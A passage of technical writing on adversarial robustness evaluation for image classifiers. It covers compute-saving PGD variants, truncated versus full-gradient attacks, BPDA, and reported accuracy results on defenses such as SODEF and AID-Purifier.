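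An attack can also save computation without shortening the network. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) describes an attack that reuses parts of the previous PGD step. Each step changes the image only slightly, so many layers receive almost the same input as before. The attack recomputes a layer only if its input has changed by more than a chosen fraction, and otherwise reuses the stored output.

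Ordinary backpropagation would treat a stored output as a constant and return a zero gradient, much as backward truncation does in a loop without input injection. Hou and colleagues therefore manually pass the gradient that reached the stored output back through the layer. On ResNet-18, with three small-image datasets, this attack was stronger than ordinary PGD at every compute budget they compared, with the largest advantage at small budgets. In adversarial training, it nearly matched ordinary PGD with less than 30% of the computation.

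These results show that cutting PGD steps can be a wasteful way to save computation. They don't show which defense iterations an attacker could safely skip, since ResNet-18 has no loop. Reusing the states of early iterations from one PGD step to the next might work in an iterative classifier, but the error in each reused state would carry into later iterations. The results also measure computation by recomputed operations rather than running time.

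### When the full gradient is the weaker choice

The procedure may rely too heavily on the full gradient. The full-loop attack was less effective than the first-pass attack on CNN-F, and Croce and colleagues warn that gradients may vanish or explode over many iterations even when every operation is differentiable. A full-gradient attack also gets fewer steps for the same compute.

Some of the failures involve gradients that are nominally full but inaccurate. SODEF's original evaluation used the adjoint method. Lee and Kim obtained a more faithful full gradient by backpropagating directly through the solver's steps, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 49.28%, more than four points below the plain classifier's.

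The procedure doesn't depend on direct backpropagation working well. The final robust accuracy counts an image as broken if any attack broke it, so adding a weak full-loop attack can't raise it. If the full-loop attack starts from the adversarial images found by the truncated attack and keeps the best image it has seen, it can't do worse than the truncated attack on a deterministic classifier. If a small step along the full gradient fails to raise the deployed classifier's loss, that is a reason to try another method, such as BPDA with several stand-ins or gradients from intermediate states.

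An evaluator can then legitimately use a mismatched objective, provided that the resulting images are tested on the deployed system. Tramèr and colleagues generally advise attacking the full defense, or a function close to it, with a loss for which higher values always mean a more successful attack. They knowingly departed from their advice about the loss when they attacked a defense that takes a majority vote among three networks. They computed the loss from the average of the networks' probabilities. This loss could rise without changing the vote, but 100 PGD steps on it reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

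But an attack that skips the defense's own computation can be just as misleading. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, AID-Purifier had 62.0% accuracy on adversarial images made against the plain classifier at a budget of 12/255. Attacking the purifier directly with BPDA reduced accuracy to 29.1%, and 1,000 steps with ten restarts reduced it to 25.0%.
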